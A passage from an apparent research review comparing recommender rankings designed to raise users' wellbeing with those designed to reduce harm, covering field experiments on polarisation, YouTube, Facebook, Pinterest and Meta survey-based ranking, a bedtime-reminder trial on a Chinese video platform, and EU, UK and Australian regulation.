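The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party. The polarisation index combined how warmly participants felt towards each party's supporters with how comfortable they were having them as friends. The index fell by 0.027 SD across all five rankers. The gap in warmth narrowed by about 1.5 points, from roughly 40, on a scale from 0 to 100.

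Stray and colleagues compare this with the growth of the gap in the United States, about 0.6 points a year over four decades, and conclude that the rankers reversed two and a half years of it. The effect is still very small, and the evidence for it is not strong. The study had ten main outcomes, and if the rankers did nothing and the outcomes were independent, at least one would show a result this strong about a fifth of the time. Other experiments provide better support. Demoting partisan hostility on X narrowed the gap by 2.1 points, and asking Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side narrowed it by about one point in a 2021 experiment by Levy.

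About half of the reduction in polarisation seems to have come from participants feeling cooler towards their own party, although neither half was statistically significant on its own. This cooling registers as an improvement on a polarisation index, but a user who has become disillusioned with their own side isn't obviously better off. General disillusionment is an unlikely explanation, because participants' trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

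The wellbeing questionnaire asked how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm and relaxed, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The rankers changed the total by −0.003 SD, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to 0.03. This rules out all but tiny average effects from changing people's desktop feeds in these ways. The published results combine the five answers, so a small rise in calm could have been offset by a fall in another answer. The researchers also put a question in the feed about whether reading the platform that day had made people angry, sad or disgusted. They found no significant effect, but too few people answered to support a firm conclusion.

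Reported experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The index was based on whether people said that, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something they thought was bad for the world. Two rankers accounted for most of the fall, Add News (0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064 SD).

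Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have replaced ones users valued. The last explanation doesn't fit the other evidence well. Add News removed nothing, while Diverse Approval replaced every post on political and social issues and had almost no effect on reported experiences. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, offers a more ordinary reason, that the team never really had a chance to test the rankers on users and improve them.

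Add News had both the largest estimated reduction in polarisation and the largest fall in users' reported experiences. A platform that optimised for users' experiences would have dropped it, while one that optimised for less hostility would have kept it. Add News was originally meant to help people tell true headlines from false ones, but it didn't, so it is unclear why it reduced polarisation.

### More use of X, less of Facebook and Reddit

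Participants' daily desktop use fell by 7% on Facebook (0.37 minutes, against an average of about 5.6) and 11% on Reddit (0.20 minutes, against about 1.8), but rose by 11% on X (0.32 minutes, against about 3). The team doesn't know why X differs from the other two. The rise on X suggests that a platform that has tuned its ranking for engagement can still increase the time people spend on it by promoting something else.

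The headline figures may describe only the two bridging rankers. They are within 0.001 minutes of the pooled results for those two on every platform, whereas a simple average of all five rankers gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X. One likely reason is that in the pooled model, the control group had the same start date as the bridging rankers, while the other three rankers started about a month later. Diverse Approval instead cut time on X by half a minute a day, about 17%.

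The Challenging Stereotypes ranker increased engagement on X but worsened people's reported experiences across the three platforms. People who received it spent 12% more time on X and took about 0.76 more actions there each day, such as likes and shares, up from an average of about two. A company looking only at engagement on X would have considered the ranker a success.

Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall further if a platform adopted such rankers itself, partly because the extension didn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Less polarised users might also share less polarising material, and politicians and journalists might change what they post to suit the new ranking. These reasons are plausible, but changing feeds on phones might also enlarge the fall in reported experiences. Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software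 that will let Bluesky users try feeds of this kind.

### Promoting good posts with and without demoting bad ones

Two of the rankers differ only in whether they also demote bad posts, so comparing them comes close to a direct test of the two objectives. Uprank Bridging ranks by the average of its six good qualities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The other ranker uses

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

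The persuasion score averages scores for fearmongering, stereotyping and related qualities such as moral outrage. The toxicity score averages scores for general toxicity, threats, insults and attacks on people's identity.

Suppose a friend's furious post about a landlord scores 0.40 for bridging, because it tells a personal story, but 0.30 for persuasion and 0.50 for toxicity. A polite explanation of tenancy law scores 0.30, 0.04 and 0.02 on the same measures. Uprank Bridging puts the friend's post first. Penalties for persuasion and toxicity reduce the friend's score to 0 and the explanation's to 0.27, so the explanation then ranks higher.

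The table compares each ranker with the control group. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Promotion only | Promotion and demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.015 SD | −0.042 SD* |
| Wellbeing | −0.006 SD | +0.003 SD |
| Reported experiences | −0.025 SD | −0.016 SD |
| Minutes a day on Facebook | −0.30 | −0.37* |
| Minutes a day on X | +0.15 | +0.48* |
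| Minutes a day on Reddit | −0.19 | −0.22* |

Stray and colleagues could not distinguish these two rankers statistically, although adding demotion seems to help with polarisation and also coincided with a significant rise in trust. One result can be significant and another not even when the difference between them is well within chance. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests the study would have needed about five times as many people in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably.

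The comparison also lacks a group that had toxic posts demoted without having good ones promoted, so it can show what demotion adds to promotion but not which works better alone. The two feeds may also have been quite similar, because compassionate, well-reasoned posts are seldom insults and moving them up already moves many insults down. The researchers have left the average toxicity of the posts each group saw for a later paper.

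Demoting toxic posts did not lower wellbeing in this experiment, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.05 SD. In the mental-health experiment, by contrast, hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms by 0.15 SD. The demotion result is mildly reassuring for platforms that want to do the same. However, users could still scroll down to the demoted posts, and a questionnaire about good moods may miss symptoms of anxiety and depression.

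On this evidence, combining promotion with demotion may help a platform reduce political hostility, but there is no reason to expect either to make users feel better.

### How engagement ranking affects readers' emotions

There would be little reason to replace engagement ranking if it already gave people what they value. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, covering the page while it did so to stop them reading ahead. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt, and said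 whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD), anxiety (0.23 SD) and sadness (0.22 SD) than the chronological tweets. They also made readers feel angrier (0.27 SD), more anxious (0.12 SD) and sadder (0.09 SD), but happier too (0.12 SD). These SDs measure how much people's answers varied from tweet to tweet, so they aren't comparable with changes in general wellbeing over several weeks.

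The algorithm seems to have favoured strong emotion of every kind. Milli and colleagues had predicted only the rise in happiness, reasoning that a company keeps the ranking changes that bring users back, and that people come back to what makes them feel good.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to optimise a single emotion. A company that measured only happiness would have concluded that engagement ranking was good for its users, and might have missed the larger rise in anger. Measuring calm would probably have revealed the problem, though the survey didn't ask about calm. Following the Hume Initiative's advice to use several measures at once would also have revealed it.

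Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose to those in the chronological timeline (by 0.06 SD). But they valued the political tweets it chose less than the chronological ones (by 0.18 SD), and the algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the same answers to build a third timeline. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they didn't mind and −1 if they didn't want more. The new timeline contained the ten highest-scoring tweets of the twenty or so, with ties broken at random.

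Readers reported less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, after these tweets than after those in the engagement timeline. The tweets were also less partisan, almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side, and less hostile, mainly because fewer attacked the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side was about the same in both timelines, and readers felt no better about either party than they did after the engagement timeline.

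Ranking by stated preference may give people a more pleasant feed made up mostly of posts they agree with. However, Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which such ranking reduced people's exposure to their own group, although that study defined groups by race or religion.

A small change to the method largely solved the problem. With only three possible scores, ties are common. If a user gave twelve of the twenty tweets the top score, for example, chance would decide which two to leave out. When the researchers broke ties by leaving out hostile tweets first, hostility towards the other side fell a great deal and exposure to the user's own side did not rise. This adds a little harm reduction to a ranking based on what users value, and by their own ratings users lose nothing, because it only chooses between tweets they rated equally.

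However, these results come from a reconstructed timeline that no participant used. It drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. Participants also said whether they wanted a tweet in the same survey that asked how it made them feel, which may have made the two answers more alike than they would be in ordinary use. A platform would have to predict preferences for posts that the user has never rated, and its mistakes would reduce the benefit.

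### Feeds ranked by users' own values

A user could instead describe what they value in general and leave the system to judge each post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* does this with psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. For someone who sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for power scores 3.

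The ratings are about as good as a single person's. They differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual people differed from the average of the others by 1.07. But an error of nearly a point is large on this scale, and it affects the order of the feed.

The first experiment tested whether 141 people could recognise a feed that promoted one of their values. They filled in a questionnaire about their values, and the researchers used posts from each person's own X feed to build pairs of feeds. One feed in each pair promoted a value the person held strongly, and the other kept X's order. Participants identified the feed promoting their value in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring but no better than chance for avoiding upsetting other people (47.1%), perhaps because a post rarely shows that its author is holding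 back.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider later correctly picked their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one, although accuracy didn't keep falling as the number of sliders grew. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed, participants actually recognised their own feed in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with several.

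Recognition is still a better test of a control than satisfaction, because users may be happy with a fake control but could recognise its effects more than half the time only by luck. The results suggest that such sliders work, but that people with complicated preferences will often not notice the effects.

The researchers also looked at what 47 people did when they could move all 19 sliders. Their original X feeds expressed pleasure and novelty most strongly, and values concerned with other people much less. The feeds they built contained more of nearly every value, but the largest increase was in posts about caring, equality, tolerance and nature. A feed that promoted only pleasant posts might not have given them these, because posts about equality or nature can be upsetting.

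Neither experiment measured mood or wellbeing, or followed participants beyond the session. People may choose admirable values on a slider and still enjoy the resulting feed less, just as users in Stray and colleagues' experiment reported worse experiences when they received more reliable news.

### Users who ask for a state

Positive-state optimisation is easiest to justify when the user has requested the state. Someone who opens a meditation app before an exam wants to be calmer or more confident, so a recommender designed to calm them does not impose anyone else's idea of a good life.

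Geninatti Cossatin and Mauro, in *Toward Personalized Meditation Recommendations for Digital Well-Being*, describe one such system. It works from 20,000 synthetic requests, such as one from a user with impostor syndrome who asks whether meditation could help them feel more confident:

1. The researchers take a catalogue of 68 meditation techniques, each with a short description and instructions.
2. Software compares the words of each request with the words of each catalogue entry and records the closest match as the right answer.
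3. A second program guesses the emotion behind the request.
4. A model learns to predict the right answer from the request, a note about its context and sometimes the guessed emotion.

The best model was right every time, but this result is close to circular. Software had generated the correct answers from the words of the requests, so the model only had to learn the same word matching. Nobody checked whether the recommended technique would help. For instance, the model assigns a 99% probability to an affirmation meditation as the answer to the request about impostor syndrome, but that figure doesn't measure whether the user would feel more confident afterwards.

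The guessed emotions were of little use. A model that used only these was right 17% of the time. The program labelled 73% of the requests "curiosity", probably because most were questions. It labelled a request from someone struggling with negative body image "confusion", although distress seems at least as likely. Geninatti Cossatin and Mauro acknowledge that future systems need data from real users and studies of their wellbeing.

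Music recommenders have used emotion for longer. They typically label songs by mood and match the labels to what a listener seems to feel or asks for, but these labels can be unreliable. *Emotion-Based Music Recommendation from Quality Annotations and Large-Scale User-Generated Tags* (2024) compared careful annotations of the emotions songs evoke with tags that ordinary users had added, and found that the two often agreed poorly. For example, one source may label a song calm and the other sad. Combining the two sources made recommendations better at predicting what people listen to, which is different from improving their mood.

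A recommender that learns which songs people play when they are sad won't necessarily cheer them up by recommending those songs. According to mood management theory, people choose entertainment that will improve a bad mood or preserve a good one. Ernst and colleagues tested the theory over two weeks with 144 music listeners, matching 6,864 short mood surveys with records of what each person streamed on Spotify. The theory's predictions mostly failed, whether the listeners or an algorithm had picked the music.

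Spotify has also studied mood directly. Popular Science's *Spotify wants to understand your body on music* reports that 426 volunteers wore a sensor on their palms while listening over 40 days, and that music and podcasts improved their moods. The result is about listening in general, so it doesn't show which songs a recommender should choose. Listening may also not have caused the improvement, because people tend to put music on when they finish work or start to exercise, and either could lift their mood without the music.

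Part of Spotify's motive was to help advertisers, and this use of data is the main worry about these systems. *Spotify as a Technology for Integrating Health Exercise and Wellness Practices* examines the company's patent applications, accounts and promotional material, and argues that it collects data on mood, heart rate and exercise largely to group listeners into audiences for advertisers. A patent application only shows what a company might do. But a record of when someone feels low is equally useful for choosing a comforting song and for timing an advert, and the listener can't see how the company uses it. Geninatti Cossatin and Mauro make a similar complaint about commercial meditation apps, whose users can't find out why the app suggested a particular session.

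None of these projects randomly assigned people to recommendations chosen for calm or confidence and then measured whether they became calmer or more confident. Two large field experiments included survey questions about calm, but neither was designed to increase it. Stray and colleagues' experiment found no change in the index that includes calm, and the experiment that demoted partisan hostility on X found no significant change in calm itself. There appears to be no large trial of positive-state optimisation in the strict sense.

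A meditation or music app would be a good place to run such an experiment. Its users have already said what they want, which makes consent simpler. The app could choose sessions for half of them by how calm it predicts they will feel, give the other half its usual recommendations, and ask everyone at random times how calm they feel. Detecting an effect of 0.15 SD would require answers from about 700 people in each group. Many more would have to start, because people seem to use meditation apps very little in everyday life, as Adams notes in a 2026 survey of 536 users. A trial that aimed to raise confidence would also need to record how people did in the exam or interview they were preparing for.

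## What platforms changed and what regulators require

Large platforms have tried mild versions of both objectives on billions of people. YouTube, Facebook and Pinterest each added survey answers, or a proxy for wellbeing, to their ranking. Most evidence about the results comes from the companies. Legislators have mostly required platforms to reduce harm, and rarely to produce a positive state.

### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

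YouTube's engineers once treated viewing time as a sign of happiness. Cristos Goodrow, later a vice-president of engineering there, sent the company's leaders an email headed "Watch time, and only watch time". He reasoned that someone who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is happier than someone who watches all of a one-minute video. YouTube later found that people could watch for longer without enjoying it, and around 2015 it began asking them whether particular recommendations had satisfied them. Stray (2020) reconstructed this change in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, using interviews, company posts and engineers' papers.

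By 2017 it was surveying nearly 10% of its users, according to Arab News. In one version of the survey, it asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "one of the worst" or something in between. It gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because people use them for different reasons.

In 2021, YouTube described a later version of the method:

1. Some users rate a video they have watched from one to five stars.
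2. Time spent on a video counts as "valued watchtime" only if the user gave it four or five stars.
3. A model learns from these ratings to predict how everyone else would have rated each video.
4. YouTube keeps some ratings out of the training data and uses them to check the predictions.

If someone watches a tennis match for 30 minutes and rates it five stars, then watches clips for 40 minutes and rates them two stars, their watch time is 70 minutes but their valued watchtime is 30.

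Satisfaction ratings don't measure whether a video is true. Goodrow conceded in 2017 that if people rated a video about a faked moon landing among the best they had watched that week, the system would recommend it more widely. YouTube now pursues both satisfaction and harm reduction in the same feed, and gives harm reduction priority when they conflict. Human evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate, intolerant or potentially harmful, and a model extends their judgements to the whole site. The ranking then demotes videos classed as "borderline", even if viewers love them. YouTube says that after it began doing this in 2019, US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. It says it aims to keep views of borderline videos from recommendations below 0.5% of all views.

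Demoting bad videos seems to have had little effect on YouTube's watch time. When YouTube stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising.

It is harder to say how much satisfaction affects the ranking. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing. Stray quotes a 2019 paper by YouTube engineers that lists liking a video among its "satisfaction objectives", so the company counts some clicks as satisfaction.

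### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

Facebook came closer to naming wellbeing as its goal. In December 2017, two of its researchers reviewed the evidence and concluded that talking to people one cares about on social media can be good for wellbeing, while passively scrolling may make people feel worse. A month later, Mark Zuckerberg told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. Stray treats this goal as a rather remote proxy for wellbeing. The proxy works only if active use improves wellbeing, the interactions people call meaningful are the right kind of active use, and a formula can recognise them.

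Documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 made the formula public. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reported the points the formula gave each action in the first half of 2018.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had roughly five or more different words. It then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

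Suppose a friend's news of illness draws six long comments from close friends. At the full value of 30 points each, they would total 180 points. A quarrel that draws 40 long comments from strangers, each counted at 0.3 of that value, would total 360. The formula gave a sympathetic comment and an insult of the same length the same number of points.

The documents also suggest a second motive, which was to increase engagement. In late 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, and Facebook built the metric in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. But it also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to estimate how many more posts people would write in response.

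The side effects appeared within a year. An internal memo from November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and warned that some publishers would exploit this. In 2019 a party's social media team in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone, but the memo's click data are consistent with these accounts. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

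Facebook had given emoji reactions five times the value of a like because choosing one takes an extra step and so suggests a stronger feeling, which could be anger. The company later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and, in 2020, planned to cut it to zero. According to a document from that July, staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. A spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 change wasn't a "sea change", since the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company keeps refining the formula.

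The change mostly worked for the business. Over 2018 it increased daily users, revenue and time spent in the feed, although by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it no longer increased visits. The best evidence on wellbeing is an internal survey of 100,000 people that Cunningham and colleagues found in the leaked documents. It compared users with a group that had gone without the change for six months and found no difference in general wellbeing. If half the respondents were in each group, the survey could have detected an effect as small as about 0.02 SD. The result is strong evidence against any useful average benefit, and it is more credible because Facebook had no reason to want it.

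### Pinterest's measure of inspiration

Pinterest makes the boldest public case for positive-state optimisation. Its *A better internet is possible* argues that AI optimises whatever metric people give it, and that the metric "must be positive mental health outcomes". Zeng, an engineering manager at Pinterest, writes that in 2023 the company became the founding signatory of a pledge whose first principle is "tuning for wellbeing". Zeng's account also describes how Pinterest uses survey answers to improve the quality of what it shows.

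Those surveys measure something narrower than mental health. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* says they cover qualities such as "inspiration" and "personal relevance". A picture of a kitchen may inspire a user without easing their anxiety. Pinterest uses the surveys to evaluate new ranking models before launch and to diagnose problems, according to the report.

Pinterest's evidence on mental health comes from a study it ran with the Greater Good Science Center at the University of California, Berkeley. For two weeks, students spent ten minutes a day on either Pinterest or online jigsaw puzzles. Social Media Today reports that stress rose as exams approached, and that seeking inspiration on Pinterest partly protected students from burnout and from feeling disconnected. The study supports a claim about using Pinterest deliberately for ten minutes a day, but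 it can't show that ranking by survey answers helps, because it compared Pinterest with puzzles and not with a differently ranked Pinterest.

### What industry staff agreed on in 2024

A workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held with 18 people from industry and research helps outsiders judge whether these three companies are typical. Five of the seven platforms represented were already using surveys about individual posts. At one, the predicted answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones, so the model accounted for about 4% of the variation between answers. Predictions this weak can still help when they affect billions of choices, but they are a poor guide to whether a given person will value a given post.

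Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Participants found that people often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. Almost everybody gives high marks when asked whether a post is "worth your time", so that question is poor at separating good posts from excellent ones. A platform can also use a survey to carry out a harm policy while appearing to listen to users. According to the paper, it can search for an innocuous question whose answers justify demoting content it already wanted to demote, and former Facebook employees say the company chose "Is this good for the world?" because the answers tracked misinformation.

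Pursuing one of these objectives often advances the other. When Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. When it predicted which posts people would dislike, based on clicks on the X that removes a post from the feed, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less prevalent.

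Participants were much less hopeful about improving wellbeing itself. Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing or polarisation by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing. One platform said that "a narrow scope works" because it is possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but quite difficult to make people happier.

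The effects on a few people may be larger than these averages. An average change of 1% can be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. The paper cites work at YouTube that tried to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the most exposed 5% of users instead of the average user. That group is probably a better target for either objective.

Companies also tend to miss slow benefits. Facebook once removed many of its quality signals for a random group of users. After a month these users had about 0.4% more views than others, but after two years they were less active. Launch tests usually last one or two weeks, so a team relying on them would have concluded that the quality signals were bad for business. Ravi Iyer, one of the paper's authors and a former Meta employee, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to persuade colleagues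 to accept a change that hurts this month's figures because it may pay off in two years.

### Fourteen days of Retentive Relevance

The live test that Bakhshi and colleagues ran at Meta shows in unusual detail how a survey enters a ranking. Their question, as the section on measurement described, asks how likely viewers are to return for similar posts. A model predicts each user's answer to it for each video, giving a probability p that the user would say "likely" or "very likely". The system then changes the video's ordinary score as follows:

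- if p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus
- if p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the strength of the penalty
- otherwise it changes nothing

A video with p = 0.2 therefore loses 0.18β, and one with p = 0.5 loses nothing. The wide middle band limits the damage from uncertain predictions. Bakhshi and colleagues compared users who had this ranking with users who had the old one.

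| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Visits per user | +0.03% |
| Rate of likes | +0.17% |
| Rate of skipped videos | −0.19% |
| Content that users reported | −1.36% |
| Other negative feedback | −1.53% |
| "Not interested" clicks | −2.6% |

(The paper also calls these changes percentage points, but that makes no sense for a count such as visits.)

The gain in visits is tiny. Somebody who opens the app ten times a day would open it about one extra time a year, with a margin of error from almost nothing to twice that. Complaints fell by much more. Bakhshi and colleagues read this as a natural alignment between what users want and better content, but another possible explanation is that the model that predicts survey answers uses signs of negative feedback as an input. Demoting videos with low predictions therefore partly means demoting videos that people are likely to complain about. A comparison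 with a ranking that simply penalised predicted complaints would have shown how much the survey added.

The test didn't include a survey of how people felt. Meta has since expanded its use of surveys. Its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports significant improvements from training the ranking of Facebook's short videos on how well the videos match people's interests. In the earlier study, answers to a question about interests hardly improved predictions of who would return, so the company may be using different surveys for different purposes.

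### What outsiders could check

Almost every figure so far in this section comes from a company or its leaked documents. Without Haugen's disclosures, the public would know that Facebook had adopted meaningful interactions as a goal, but not about the points, the memo on negative comments or the survey that found no gain in wellbeing. When Arab News reported on YouTube's surveys, YouTube did not release recommendation or satisfaction data for individual videos, so outsiders could not compare the two.

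Outsiders can test some user controls. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, studied buttons such as "Not interested" with automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic, so that YouTube would recommend more of it. This kind of audit suits harm reduction far better than positive-state optimisation, because an automated account can record which videos YouTube recommends but not whether a viewer would find them satisfying.

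Researchers can also cooperate with platforms. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, a WIRED article by a group of academics, describes an experiment with Meta in which Facebook's ranking responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. Unlike the browser-extension studies, such work needs the company's permission.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studied a campaign meant to help people sleep. It ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where more than 400 million people a day watch an endless feed, typically for about 1.8 hours. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and they should go to bed.

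From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform promoted these clips to a randomly chosen 10% of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., their ranking became

score of a reminder = usual score + b

where b is a bonus that the platform has kept secret. The bonus lasted only until the user's feed had included one reminder, so it could change at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user received in a day. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

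| Outcome | Campaign week | Following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |
| Total use | +2.18% | About +1% for six weeks, then no clear difference |
| Watching live streams | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Only 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, who could still come across one without the bonus. If the reminders caused the whole difference between the groups, they nearly doubled late-night use among people who saw one because of the campaign. As expected, people who never opened the app at night showed no change.

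*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* explains the rise by the process described earlier, in which a campaign reveals an interest that the recommender had underestimated. When people who liked celebrities watched a reminder, the system recorded interest in a celebrity video, and its objective did not distinguish this from interest in going to bed. Because the new data remained after the bonus ended, later updates gave these people more of what celebrity fans tend to watch.

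The feeds changed in roughly this way. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9%, to anime by 2.5% and to sports by 1.3%, while the shares for cars and books fell by 1.8% and 2.4%. Across 38 categories, those that celebrity fans had watched most before the campaign tended to gain most. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed recommended in nearly every category. A message that merely persuaded or amused people would probably not have had such broad effects for so long.

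The increase in use is well established because the platform assigned users at random, but the explanation is less certain. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that users liked celebrities. Perhaps people who stay up later watch more gaming videos late at night. The researchers expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fit that pattern, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The researchers also can't fully rule out that friendly celebrities made people like the app more, although live-stream viewing didn't rise, which counts against this explanation.

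The campaign aimed to get people to stop watching, and by that standard it failed badly. A company that judged it by how many people watched a reminder would have called it a success. The study did not measure sleep or wellbeing, only use. Some of the extra viewing may have been more enjoyable, since the feed seems to have matched people's tastes better.

Platforms could possibly remedy this by keeping responses to wellbeing messages out of the recommender's training data, or by changing the objective at night, for example by giving no credit for watch time after 1 a.m. The trial tested neither remedy, but it does show that adding a wellbeing message to a feed is different from ranking for wellbeing, because the recommender still optimises for engagement after the message.

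A field experiment on body image suggests a similar problem. In *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, Solheim and Wang (2026) state that algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity, the movement that encourages people to accept their bodies. A likely reason is that both kinds of video are about bodies and attract some of the same viewers. A person looking for reassurance may get dieting tips, and if they watch, a system that counts views will record the recommendation as a success.

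The statement appears in the registration of a follow-up study and gives no effect size, so it can't show how common the problem is. For the follow-up, researchers plan to assign at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 to short feeds that include body-positive videos, weight-loss videos, both or neither. They will ask what participants would pay to avoid each kind of video, test whether participants manage to skip what they wanted to avoid, and measure their mood and body image. The study would compare stated preferences, behaviour and wellbeing in the same people, which few of the platforms' own tests have done.

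### What the law asks

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks from their recommender systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, such as changing the ranking. Independent auditors check their compliance, and approved researchers can request data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The law treats wellbeing only as something to protect from "serious negative consequences", so a platform can meet that standard without improving its users' wellbeing.

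The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and to protect children from harmful content. Since July 2025, a code from Ofcom, the regulator, has required riskier services to keep pornography and posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. In 2023 Ofcom also proposed that certain riskier services collect safety metrics whenever they test a change to their recommender on users, and it included this measure in its first code on illegal content a year later. The metrics should show whether the change would expose people to more illegal content. The rule is modest but sensible because it adds a measure of harm to launch tests that already count clicks, though it doesn't require platforms to measure whether users are more satisfied.

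According to The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds*, an Australian proposal would require platforms to let users opt out of the algorithm and see a feed of posts from friends, family and pages they follow. Platforms would also have to protect under-18s from pornography, bullying and content that glorifies crime or encourages eating disorders, or risk large fines. The EU already requires its largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

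An opt-out helps only those who use it. In a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. Fewer probably would in practice, since most platforms at the 2024 workshop said only a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following. The default setting matters more than the option to change it. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Opting out also does not necessarily make a feed safer, since content from untrustworthy sources increased in Facebook's chronological feed experiment.

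Court cases focus on harm too. In a landmark trial in Los Angeles in 2026, technology companies faced accusations of creating "addiction machines". This kind of claim concerns the design of a product more than any particular post, so a company can't answer it just by removing content that breaks its rules. But it still depends on an injury, so hardly anyone can sue over a feed that failed to make them calm.

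Legislators have good reasons for this emphasis. As Popper argued, people agree more easily about misery than about happiness. Regulators can also check whether a company has reduced harmful exposure by counting views or running test accounts. A duty to raise wellbeing would be nearly unenforceable if even large ranking changes move it by less than 0.05 SD, because a company that tried and one that did nothing could report the same result. A government that told companies which moods to produce in its citizens would also have a tool for calming people who were angry with it.

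These laws mostly leave engagement as the objective. A platform can meet every duty to remove harmful posts and still replace them with whatever keeps people watching. It may also satisfy an auditor without protecting anybody, for instance by showing versions of harmful posts that score low on the auditor's detector.

Regulators could require companies to measure wellbeing without requiring them to increase it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute urges policymakers to require publicly audited assessments of recommenders' long-term effects on people, along with protective defaults. These assessments would need groups of users who go without new features for a year or more. Most platforms don't run such comparisons for longer than a business quarter, so the rule would produce evidence that many companies lack.
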